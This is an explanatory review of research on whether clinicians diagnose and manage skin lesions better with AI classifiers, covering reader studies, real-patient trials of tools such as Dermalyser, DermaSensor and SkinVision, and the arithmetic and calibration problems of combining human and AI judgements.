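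Groh and colleagues suggest that many generalists know too little about how disease looks on dark skin to judge whether the software's suggestion can be ruled out. They also found that primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light, which fits this explanation. Software that is equally accurate on light and dark skin therefore doesn't guarantee equal benefit to patients, and a clinic can find out whether they benefit equally only by measuring the accuracy of clinicians' final answers. It is unclear whether the same thing happens with skin cancer, since the experiment included few cancers. The main exception was cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can resemble eczema. Dermatologists recognised it 18% of the time alone and 26% with the ordinary software, with no loss of specificity.

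Wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of leading diagnoses by only 1.2 points in this study, a drop that could be due to chance. The physicians learned the correct answer after every image, which may have taught them when to distrust the software. They also had fewer correct answers to begin with than the raters in the 2020 study, so there were fewer for wrong suggestions to change.

The layout of the buttons had a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. Half the physicians saw the button for making the AI's suggestion their leading diagnosis above the other options, and half saw it below them. Moving it to the bottom made dermatologists' assisted leading diagnoses 12 percentage points less accurate, more than the nine points they had gained from the AI. They accepted suggestions about as often, but more often placed them lower in their list of diagnoses.

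### Why a better name may not change the treatment

Patients benefit when clinicians make better decisions about how to manage a lesion, but most experiments measure only the diagnosis. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) measured both in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*. They asked 89 dermatologists to diagnose each lesion and then choose whether to dismiss, monitor, locally treat or excise it.

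| | No AI | Standard network | Network trained on consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, all lesions | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Best management, all lesions | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Melanomas named correctly | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Melanomas excised | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

With the standard network, the share of melanomas that the dermatologists diagnosed correctly rose by seven percentage points, but the share they excised rose by only three, which could easily be chance. This is partly because, even unaided, they excised more melanomas than they recognised, since a lesion only has to look suspicious to justify removal. In those cases the software could correct the diagnosis without changing the treatment.

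A better diagnosis can also leave the plan unchanged when a lesion is harmless. A dermatologist who learns that a "mole" is really a seborrhoeic keratosis will still leave it alone. The scoring in this experiment also made management harder to get right, because the researchers counted only dismissal as the best choice for a benign lesion. A dermatologist who correctly named a mole but chose to monitor it got no credit for the decision.

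The second network improved management decisions more because its training took account of how serious different mistakes were. Dermatologists drew up a table of rewards and penalties, with a heavy penalty for missing a melanoma, and the software was trained to maximise its total. Its average accuracy across diagnoses barely changed, from 77.8% to 79.2%, but its sensitivity for melanoma rose from 61.4% to 79.5%. Developers may be able to get much of this benefit without retraining a network. When Barata and colleagues tested the software alone on a simple choice between excising and dismissing a lesion, adjusting the standard network's threshold worked about as well.

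AI could also spare patients unnecessary surgery, but the evidence for this is thin. Tschandl and colleagues showed 11 physicians the records of their own past patients, without telling them so, along with the network's probabilities. Correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. In 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, the physicians switched from excision to monitoring, without a matching rise in cancers left in place. But they had first seen these patients in person and were now judging photographs, and no comparison group reconsidered the cases without AI, so some of the switches may have come from the second look.

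By contrast, if dermatologists act as they say they would, AI will add biopsies more readily than it removes them. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a study in which 76% said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if the AI called it malignant. In the same study, 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy a suspicious lesion if the AI called it benign.

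AI made little difference in a study of routine referrals. *Diagnostic performance of human-artificial intelligence (AI) collaboration in teledermoscopy*, a poster by Nätterdahl, Krakowski and colleagues for a 2026 summit in Vienna, describes 21 dermatologists who reassessed 1,597 routine teledermatology cases, first without and then with a classifier covering eight diagnoses. Correct management rose from 85% to 86%, which was not a significant change. Sensitivity for cancer rose from 80% to 81% and specificity from 90% to 91%. Sensitivity improved most clearly for actinic keratoses and dermatofibromas, and dermatofibromas are harmless lumps that rarely need treatment.

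These dermatologists had less room to improve than the raters in the 2020 experiment. Two-thirds had more than eight years' experience, and they saw the usual mix of referred cases rather than equal numbers of seven diagnoses. When they disagreed with the software, they corrected 41% of their wrong diagnoses and abandoned 15% of their right ones. At those rates, disagreements improve accuracy overall only if the dermatologists were initially wrong in more than about 27% of them, and skilled dermatologists may not be wrong that often.

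The average difference was one point, but the software led the dermatologists to correct their management of seven melanomas they had initially missed. Nätterdahl and colleagues don't report how many melanomas the dermatologists managed worse after using the software, so the net benefit could be smaller than seven.

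## Do the gains hold with real patients?

Only a few studies have tested clinicians and AI during actual care, and their results are more mixed than those of studies that used stored images. Clinics differ from reader studies in several ways that could shrink the benefit, including that cancer is rarer. If 6% of 1,000 patients have cancer, raising sensitivity by five percentage points finds three more cancers, while lowering specificity by five points causes 47 more false alarms. In the 2020 experiment, where 43% of lesions were malignant, the same changes would find 21 more cancers and cause 29 more false alarms per 1,000.

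The clinician can also feel the lesion, ask whether it has changed and compare it with the patient's other moles, so the software may add less to what they already know.

Mistakes with real patients also have consequences. Helenason, Ekström and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system*, interviewed 15 Swedish primary care doctors who had tried a prototype of Dermalyser, a melanoma app, on a simulated patient. One said it would be hard to dismiss a suspicious-looking lesion even if the app classified it as benign. Such software can't spare patients surgery if doctors won't act on its benign results. Outside an experiment, a busy doctor can also ignore the output or never open the app.

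Most studies with real patients have measured only how accurate the tool is, not whether it changes clinicians' decisions or leaves patients better off.

### Accuracy in patients as they arrive

The later version of Dermalyser did well in Swedish primary care. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based decision support* (Papachristou, Söderholm and colleagues, 2024), doctors at 36 centres used the app on 253 lesions that had raised some suspicion of melanoma. They photographed each lesion through a dermatoscope, and the app reported whether it detected evidence of melanoma. Twenty-one of the lesions were melanomas, all thin or still confined to the top layer of skin.

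The app detected 20 of the 21 melanomas (95.2% sensitivity) and raised about 36 false alarms (84.5% specificity). A flagged lesion therefore had a 36% chance of being melanoma, and a cleared lesion about 0.5%. With so few melanomas, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 76%. The researchers also describe the reported sensitivity and specificity as maximums, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse. Papachristou co-founded Dermalyser, according to the conflict-of-interest statement reproduced by ReachMD.

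The study can't show whether the app helped anyone, because every patient had surgery or a referral to a dermatologist whatever the app reported. This was a sensible way to protect patients and measure accuracy, but it meant the app couldn't change what the doctors did. OncLive's *AI Support Tool Demonstrates Detection Utility for Melanoma at Primary Care Practices* reports that the researchers called for further studies, preferably randomised, to establish the tool's usefulness.

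AJMC's *AI Based Smartphone App Proves Reliable in Diagnosis of Melanoma* reports that the researchers also warned against using the app on all of a patient's lesions because of the false alarms. At the same specificity, someone with 50 harmless moles would get about eight of them.

Other tools have done much worse with real patients. In a 2023 study by Menzies and colleagues, included in the review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, two algorithms assessed the same 55 melanomas. One identified 28 and the other 9, while expert dermatologists identified 34.

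### What doctors do with the answer

The best randomised evidence on doctors' diagnoses comes from South Korea. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms*, Han and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 576 patients with suspicious lesions to be examined with or without real-time help from an AI. The doctors, four dermatology residents and four trainees from outside dermatology, diagnosed 53.9% of cases correctly with AI and 43.8% without it.

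The gain came from the trainees, who were right 54.7% of the time with AI and 30.7% without. The published totals imply that the residents scored about 53% with AI and 57% without, a difference that could easily be chance. So the AI brought trainees up to roughly the residents' level. The least experienced also gained most in the reader studies. However, the trial involved only eight doctors at one hospital, and it measured diagnosis but not treatment.

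Dermatologists improved with AI in a 2023 study by Winkler and colleagues, in which 22 dermatologists assessed 228 lesions from 188 patients. It was the only study in the review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues with sensitivity and specificity figures for dermatologists using AI.

| | Melanomas caught (of 38) | False alarms (of 190) |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 32 | 53 |
| Software alone | 31 | 21 |
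| Dermatologists with software | 38 | 31 |

The assisted dermatologists' sensitivity appears to have been 100%, not the 91.9% given in the review's abstract. The review's counts show no missed melanomas, and 91.9% is the average of 100% and the 83.7% specificity.

This is a much larger gain than the one-point improvement Nätterdahl and colleagues found in routine teledermatology. One likely reason is that Winkler's dermatologists had more false alarms to correct, since their unaided specificity was 72%, against 90% in Nätterdahl's study. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues also rated Winkler's study at high risk of bias, partly because it left out many of the harmless lesions that clinics normally see. All 38 melanomas were caught, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be several per cent.

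Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, asked dermatologists what they would do with a lesion before and after they saw an algorithm's output. The patients had already agreed to a biopsy, so the dermatologists' answers were statements of intent. The dermatologists would also have struggled to use the algorithm as a reason to skip a biopsy, because it flagged 318 of the 508 other lesions as well as 92 of the 95 melanomas.

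*Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) reports a small Dutch pilot in which GPs saw an app's risk ratings for their own patients' skin lesions. The GPs never changed their working diagnosis after seeing a rating, but they changed the treatment plan for 5 of about 45 patients. The pilot was too small to show whether the new plans were better.

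### DermaSensor: more cancers referred, and more of everything else

DermaSensor is a handheld device for doctors who aren't dermatologists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in January 2024 to help these doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 or over who have a suspicious lesion. The doctor touches a probe to the lesion, and software analyses how the skin scatters white light rather than classifying a photograph. The screen then shows either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and "Investigate Further" comes with a score from 1 to 10.

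The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* (2024), describes the main study of the device. Thirty primary care doctors in the US and Australia enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 suspicious lesions, all of which were biopsied. The device flagged 95.5% of the 224 high-risk lesions (including cancers and highly atypical moles), while the doctors caught 83.0% on their own. But the device correctly ruled out only 20.7% of the benign lesions, compared with 54.2% for the doctors. It flagged four in five lesions overall, and about one in six of those it flagged was high-risk.

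The device does somewhat better than doctors would if they simply referred more patients to catch more cancers. The FDA estimated that if the doctors had lowered their threshold for referral enough to match the device's sensitivity, their specificity would have dropped to 9.0%.

The device's score is more informative than its flag. About 5% of lesions scoring 1 or 2 were high-risk, barely more than the 3.4% among lesions the device cleared, compared with 61% of those scoring 10. But the scores weren't very repeatable. Even a "Monitor" result recurred on a second scan only 46% of the time.

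Results for melanoma, the most dangerous of the three target cancers, varied between studies. The device flagged 24 of 29 melanomas in the main study. In *Multicenter prospective blinded melanoma detection study*, which covered 440 lesions that dermatologists had chosen to biopsy, it flagged 42 of 44.

The doctors in the main study never saw the result, so none of this shows how doctors use it. To assess that, the FDA relied on three reader studies, in which primary care doctors looked at images and chose whether to refer the patient.

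| Lesions shown | Doctors | Sensitivity, without → with device | Specificity, without → with device |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cancers and benign lesions | 108 | 82.0% → 91.4% | 44.2% → 32.4% |
| Mainly pigmented lesions | 77 | 80.5% → 86.3% | 45.7% → 35.1% |
| Lesions suggestive of melanoma | 118 | 73.7% → 81.8% | 44.2% → 38.6% |

In all three studies, the doctors referred more cancers and more harmless lesions. If the changes in the first study carried over to 1,000 lesions like those in the main study, doctors would refer about 13 more high-risk lesions and 101 more benign ones. That may be worthwhile where dermatologists have time to see the extra patients, but not where seeing them delays everyone else.

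In the study of pigmented lesions, the device led doctors to change their minds and correctly decide to refer 248 times, but also to wrongly drop a referral 49 times. That ratio is favourable, but the doctors were judging images in a test where half the lesions were malignant, so we can't tell from this what they would do with a patient in front of them and a long waiting list for dermatology.

### Apps in patients' hands

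The largest randomised trial offered the software to members of the public. *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* describes the Dutch SPOT trial, which enrolled 19,009 members of a health insurer in the Rotterdam area. Researchers offered three-fifths of them free access to SkinVision, an app that rates a phone photograph of a lesion as low, medium or high risk. The rest had usual care. The table shows the results after a year. The melanoma figures come from MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*.

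| | Offered the app | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Diagnosed with melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Insurance claim for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Mean cost per person | €63 | €47 |

The difference in skin cancer could be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from slightly fewer cancers in the app group to 0.85 percentage points more, which would be an increase of over a third. The trial therefore didn't establish that the app improves detection, but it didn't rule out a worthwhile improvement either. The increase in care for benign lesions is much more certain.

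Trial leader Marlies Wakkee told a 2026 conference that the result had left her team "a bit flabbergasted". MDedge reports that she attributed it to participants being unusually concerned about their skin. Of the roughly 226,000 people invited, those who took part were nearly three times as likely to have a cancer or precancer diagnosed as those who didn't respond. The researchers had told participants what the trial was about and advised them to see their GP about any worrying lesion. Many in the usual-care group may have done so, leaving fewer cancers for the app to reveal.

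This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the extra care for benign lesions, since both groups had volunteered for the same trial. If it's right, the app would probably be most helpful to people who wouldn't otherwise see a doctor, and they may be the least likely to use it. By 2021, insurers had made the app available to 2.2 million Dutch people, but only about 1% had started using it.

False alarms probably account for some of the added visits. The SPOT researchers cite four earlier studies in which the app's specificity ranged from 27% to 83%. Patients may also see a doctor despite a low-risk rating. Wakkee's team asked 50 patients who wanted to see their GP about a lesion whether they would still go after a low-risk rating, and only half said they would stay at home.

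SkinVision helped fund the trial. The trial's second phase has longer follow-up, but both groups get the app in that phase, so it can't provide a long-term comparison with people who never had it.

Even a correct diagnosis may not tell a member of the public what to do next. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment at Google in which 2,345 people looked at other patients' photographs and medical histories and imagined the condition was their own. The experiment was a randomised survey and none of the participants was seeking care, although Lutton (2026), in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, calls it a cohort study in the headline.

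People who saw an AI's suggestions named the condition correctly 23% of the time, compared with 8% for those using ordinary search tools. The AI group was no better at choosing the next step, such as a home remedy or an urgent appointment, and 30% of their choices were less urgent than dermatologists advised, compared with 27% in the search group. A third group, who saw dermatologists' diagnoses in the same display instead of the AI's, chose the right next step 63.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the search group, so even near-perfect software would have helped only a little with this display.

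### The trial due in 2027

Dermatology has no completed trial of clinicians using AI on the scale of Sweden's randomised mammography trial. The closest trial, of the AI tool Dermalyser, began in November 2025 and is sponsored by Linköping University. According to Clinical Trials Finder's *Artificial Intelligent Decision Support for Skin Cancer Diagnostics in Primary Care*, the trial will enrol 3,000 patients at about 30 primary care centres in Sweden, Germany, Scotland, the Netherlands and Australia.

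The trial is cluster-randomised, so whole centres rather than individual patients are randomly assigned to start with or without the app. The centres swap once 1,500 patients have joined. Each centre can therefore be compared with itself, which matters because centres differ in their patients and referral habits. However, doctors who start with the app may learn from it and carry that skill into the period without it, which would make the app look less useful than it is.

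Doctors in the app period can use the app when they think it is worthwhile, and they still make the decision. The trial can therefore show whether making the app available changes how many cancers doctors find and how many harmless lesions they remove or refer, which the 2024 accuracy study could not show. But if results are similar in the two periods, the researchers will need to know how often doctors opened the app to tell whether it didn't help or was rarely used.

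Missed cancers will take longer to count, because a lesion that a doctor leaves alone has no biopsy result. The researchers plan to follow patients for up to five years, but WhichTrial's entry for the trial gives an estimated completion date of 31 May 2027, only 19 months after the start. Any results published then can cover only early misses. The trial is also unlikely to show whether the app saves lives, because most people with early melanoma survive and few of the 3,000 patients will die of skin cancer. It excludes people with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, so it will provide no evidence on whether the app is safe or useful for them.

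## When can a clinician and a classifier together beat either alone?

In the main skin-lesion experiments, clinicians using software became about as accurate as the software alone, but not more accurate. To do better, a clinician has to accept the software's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how demanding that is.

### Telling good advice from bad

Suppose a clinician and an AI each judge 1,000 lesions as benign or malignant. The clinician is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is also right on 80% of the lesions the clinician gets wrong.

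| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 560 | 140 |
| Clinician wrong | 240 | 60 |

When they agree, the AI's answer changes nothing. When they disagree, the AI could correct the clinician on 240 lesions and mislead them on 140. If the clinician accepts a share *a* of the correct conflicting advice and a share *b* of the wrong conflicting advice:

team accuracy = 0.70 + 0.24*a* − 0.14*b*

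A clinician who always defers (*a* = *b* = 1) scores 0.80, the same as the AI alone. That beats the unaided clinician, but *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a human should then be involved at all, legal and ethical reasons aside. A clinician who accepts good and bad advice equally often can't get above 0.80. The pair beats the AI only if the clinician rejects wrong suggestions on more lesions than they reject correct ones. A clinician who accepted every correct suggestion and rejected every wrong one would reach 0.94.

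In practice, clinicians reject too many of the AI's corrections for the pair to beat the AI alone. In Nätterdahl's teledermatology study, *a* was 41% and *b* was 15%. These rates are respectable, since the dermatologists changed wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones. But the formula then gives an accuracy of 78%, which is higher than the clinician's alone but lower than the AI's, because the clinician avoids 119 of the AI's errors but rejects 142 of its corrections.

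### Errors in common

The 94% ceiling holds only if the clinician's errors and the classifier's are independent. If *q* is the share of lesions that both get wrong, the formula becomes 0.70 + (0.30 − *q*)*a* − (0.20 − *q*)*b*, and the best possible accuracy is 1 − *q*. The last column below is calculated for a clinician who accepts 80% of the good advice and 30% of the bad.

| Both wrong | AI could correct | AI could mislead | Best possible | With 80% and 30% accepted |
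|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (independent) | 24% | 14% | 94% | 85.0% |
| 13% | 17% | 7% | 87% | 81.5% |
| 20% (full overlap) | 10% | 0% | 80% | 78.0% |

In the last row, the clinician misdiagnoses every lesion that the AI misdiagnoses. The clinician therefore can't correct any of the AI's errors, and overriding the AI always lowers accuracy.

Skin lesions probably fall somewhere between these extremes. A clinician and a network are both likely to miss a melanoma that looks exactly like an ordinary mole. But they have most to gain from working together when each uses information the other lacks. For example, the network may use the sun damage around a lesion, as in the 2020 experiment, and the clinician can ask the patient whether the lesion has changed.

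### How far a flag should move a clinician

A clinician doesn't have to treat the software's answer as something to accept or reject outright. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far to move. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a classifier's answer is the rate at which it gives that answer for cancers divided by the rate for harmless lesions. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 45%, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.55, or 1.73, for a flag and 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or 0.11, for a clearance.

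Suppose a dermatologist examines a lesion and puts the chance of cancer at 20%, or odds of 0.25. If the classifier flags the lesion, the odds rise to 0.43, a probability of 30%. If it clears the lesion, the odds fall to 0.028, a probability of 2.7%.

This calculation assumes that, within cancers and within harmless lesions, the software's errors are unrelated to the dermatologist's impression. For example, the software must be no more likely to flag a harmless lesion that looks alarming to the dermatologist than one that doesn't. That is hard to believe when both are judging the same irregular border and uneven colour.

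If the assumption fails, the dermatologist counts the same evidence twice. The border has already helped raise their estimate to 20%, and they raise it again because the software flagged the lesion partly because of its border. Suppose that, among lesions this suspicious, the software flags 97% of the cancers and 80% of the harmless lesions. The likelihood ratio for a flag is then only 1.21, so a flag should raise the estimate to 23%, not 30%.

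Double counting can do more damage when the software displays a percentage. If the errors are independent and both estimates start from the same base rate, the rule is:

combined odds = clinician's odds × AI's odds ÷ base-rate odds

In a clinic where 6% of patients have cancer, a clinician's estimate of 20% and an AI's estimate of 30% combine to 63% if they rest on separate evidence. The result is higher than either estimate because both are well above the clinic's 6% rate. If both rest on the same visual cues, the true figure could be close to 30%.

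### What radiologists did with an AI's probabilities

The most detailed evidence on whether clinicians combine information this way comes from chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw some cases with the image alone, some with an AI's probabilities added, some with the patient's clinical history added and some with both. The AI used only the image. Sixty-eight of the radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI, so the researchers could track how each person's estimates changed.

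The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, and their main results cover two broad types of abnormality. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, with an area under the curve of 0.85. Statistically combining the AI's probability with the radiologist's own would have raised this to 0.88.

Seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although it moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. But seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

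The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and worse when it gave a middling one. They also did worse with it when they were confident, before seeing its prediction, that there was no abnormality. Someone who followed Bayes' rule and knew how reliable the AI was would not lose accuracy this way, because they could give an uninformative prediction no weight.

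To find out what had gone wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their estimates:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds)

With perfect updating, the weights on the AI's evidence (*b*) and on the radiologist's own reading (*d*) would both be 1. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. In that model, they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although the two were strongly related.

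People can underweight the AI and double-count its evidence at the same time, because the first error affects how far they move their estimates and the second affects the direction. Suppose the AI gives a 30% chance of an abnormality that only 15% of patients have. On its own, that is a reason to be more suspicious. But a radiologist who has already noticed the same faint shadow, and thinks the chance is higher than 30%, should perhaps become less suspicious. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates where correct updating would have lowered them.

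According to the model, the double counting made radiologists worse on some cases. Underweighting alone would only have wasted some of the AI's value. The researchers conclude that either the radiologist or the AI should handle most cases alone, unless training can correct these errors.

In a skin clinic, a clearance with a likelihood ratio of 0.11 should lower a dermatologist's estimate of the chance of cancer from 20% to 2.7%. A dermatologist who applied the same weighting, giving the clearance a weight of 0.26 and their own estimate full weight, would lower it only to about 12% and would probably still want a biopsy. Nobody has estimated these weights for dermatologists, but a weight of 0.26 is consistent with the survey described earlier, in which most said they were reluctant to drop a biopsy.

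The study is a limited guide to current practice. It used an academic AI model from 2019, and it measured accuracy as agreement with experts because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, which is much less practice than months of daily use would give them.

### Why some readers gain more than others

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, so a clinic would like to know in advance who will. In 2024, members of the same team reanalysed the results of 140 of the radiologists. Years of experience, a chest speciality and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited. Accuracy without the AI did not reliably predict it either.

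That last result is surprising, because reader studies often report that weaker clinicians gain most. Some of those reports may reflect regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to do badly on the unaided cases looks weak, and their return to normal on the aided cases looks like a benefit of AI. The team avoided this by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. The PanDerm experiment is less prone to this error because its researchers grouped clinicians using separate introductory tests.

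The AI's accuracy on each case was a better predictor. The radiologists' estimates improved slightly when the AI was within 20 percentage points of the expert panel, and worsened by about 17 points in the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked again at all 227 radiologists and considered a second trait, how well their confidence matched their accuracy. A radiologist who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time is well calibrated in this sense. Among radiologists with similar calibration, the less accurate gained more from the AI. Among those with similar accuracy, the better calibrated gained more, presumably because they could better tell when they needed help.

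These associations are modest. Across 15 findings, average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, and a one-standard-deviation improvement in calibration was associated with a further gain of about half a percentage point. The association with calibration was not statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists, or when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration. It is too weak a basis for deciding who should get the software, but it is a reason to show clinicians how often they are right when they feel sure.

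Readers also change how they respond to an AI's findings as they gain experience with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of its positive findings, but by the second year only 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others rejected almost none.

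Rising agreement could mean that the radiologists learned when to trust the AI, or that they stopped checking. In the terms used above, *a* and *b* may both have risen. Some overrides may have been mistaken. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. But treatment may have dissolved some of those clots, and only some patients had a second scan.

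### Evidence from other tasks

People and AI working together often fail to beat the better of the two alone, in medicine and well beyond it. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

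People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, where the AI was equally accurate on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
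| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the pattern could arise without it. Suppose the acceptance rates are still those from Nätterdahl's study, 41% of good advice and 15% of bad, but the accuracies are swapped, so that the clinician is right 80% of the time and the AI 70%. The pair now scores 82%, above both, although the clinician is no better than before at telling good advice from bad. People who mostly keep their own opinion benefit from AI when they are more accurate than it is.

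The most experienced dermatologists, who did slightly better than PanDerm in the 2026 JAMA Dermatology test, seem most likely to do better with a classifier than either would alone. Novices can improve more in absolute terms and still do worse than the classifier alone.

Results varied widely around the average, and many of the experiments used members of the public rather than professionals. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision, so the average is weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

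*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern with newer AI. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), but the combination was again worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also excluded simple classifiers, so the paper is weaker evidence about skin-lesion software than about AI in general.

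Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such experiments underestimate what people can do. They re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that the typical participant had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), whereas without feedback it did worse (*g* = −0.17).

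The objection is reasonable, since nobody can learn when to trust an adviser without finding out when it was right, but the evidence for it is weak. Both estimates are compatible with no difference between the combination and the better partner alone, and no experiment in the review randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The experiment by Groh and colleagues is consistent with the objection, because it gave feedback after every image and wrong suggestions did little harm.

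Clinics provide poor feedback by comparison. Biopsy results take days or weeks, and lesions that look harmless are usually never biopsied. A dermatologist will therefore learn about many of the software's false alarms but very few of its missed cancers. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

### Letting a formula combine the two opinions

A computer can combine the clinician's judgement with the classifier's output, without the clinician having to weigh the AI's advice. In the 2020 skin-lesion study, the combination that beat both the clinician and the classifier worked this way.

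*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) worked out when a person and a classifier together can beat either alone. People and neural networks labelled 4,800 pictures of everyday things, such as bears, boats and ovens, with visual noise added to make them harder to recognise. Each person gave one label and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while the networks gave a probability for every label. A statistical model learned from pictures with known answers how reliable each source was and how closely their judgements were related. It then calculated the most probable label for new pictures.

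A person's judgements had a correlation of about 0.4 with a network's, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. For two equally skilled partners, the theory implies that combining them multiplies their ability to separate right labels from wrong ones by:

√(2 ÷ (1 + *ρ*))

When the correlation *ρ* is 0.7, the gain is about 8%, and when it is 0.4, the gain is about 20%. A classifier can be a more useful second opinion than an equally accurate colleague because it makes different mistakes. But it has to be reasonably accurate. When the researchers paired a person with one of the weaker networks, the pair did not always beat two people.

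The correlation of 0.4 may not hold for skin lesions. Dermatologists learn to look for particular structures, and a network trained on their diagnoses may learn to look for the same ones. A clinic could estimate the correlation from its own records if clinicians entered a diagnosis and a confidence rating independently of the software.

### Why calibration isn't enough

Combining probabilities seems to require well-calibrated inputs. In the earlier example, a clinician's 20% and an AI's 30% combined to give 63%. If only 15% of the lesions that the AI rates at 30% are cancer, the correct combined probability is 41%.

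Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that better calibration doesn't always improve the combination. They studied a common formula that multiplies the classifier's probability for each diagnosis by how often the clinician gives their present answer when that diagnosis is correct. Suppose a classifier puts a lesion at 40% melanoma and 60% mole, and the clinician calls it melanoma. If that clinician says "melanoma" for 70% of melanomas and 10% of moles, the formula gives 0.28 for melanoma and 0.06 for mole, or an 82% chance of melanoma.

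The formula's result is right if the clinician used separate evidence. But if the clinician judged from the same image, and the classifier had already extracted everything useful from it, the correct answer is still 40%. The formula counts the same evidence twice, so the combined estimate is overconfident even when the classifier is perfect.

The researchers tested this on HAM10000's dermoscopic images, using other computer models as simulated clinicians. When the simulated clinician knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the combination worked best with the best-calibrated classifier. When the simulated clinician was a copy of the classifier looking at the same image, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated classifier, presumably because the miscalibration partly offset the error from counting the same evidence twice. Similarly, when the researchers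 used real people's labels for everyday pictures, the best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combination. No dermatologists took part, so the experiment demonstrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is in practice.

Calibration has also helped less than hoped when people see a classifier's confidence scores and decide for themselves. Nalisnick and colleagues describe one study in which people tended to do better with deliberately skewed scores, and another in which showing the scores helped whether or not they were calibrated.

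One theoretical explanation, from Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, is that ordinary calibration ignores what the clinician knows. Suppose the software gives each lesion in a group a 20% chance of being cancer, and 20% of them are. The share might be 8% among the two-thirds that the dermatologist finds unremarkable and 44% among the rest. The software is well calibrated overall, but its 20% estimate is misleading for both sets of lesions. A more useful system would be calibrated separately at each level of the clinician's suspicion.

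To build a tool that combines the software's score with the clinician's suspicion, developers would need clinicians to record their suspicion before seeing the software's output, and then follow the lesions to a diagnosis. They would also need many patients. At 60 cancers per 1,000 referrals, dividing the cases by both score and suspicion would leave only a handful of cancers in many groups, so most clinics would have to pool their records with others.

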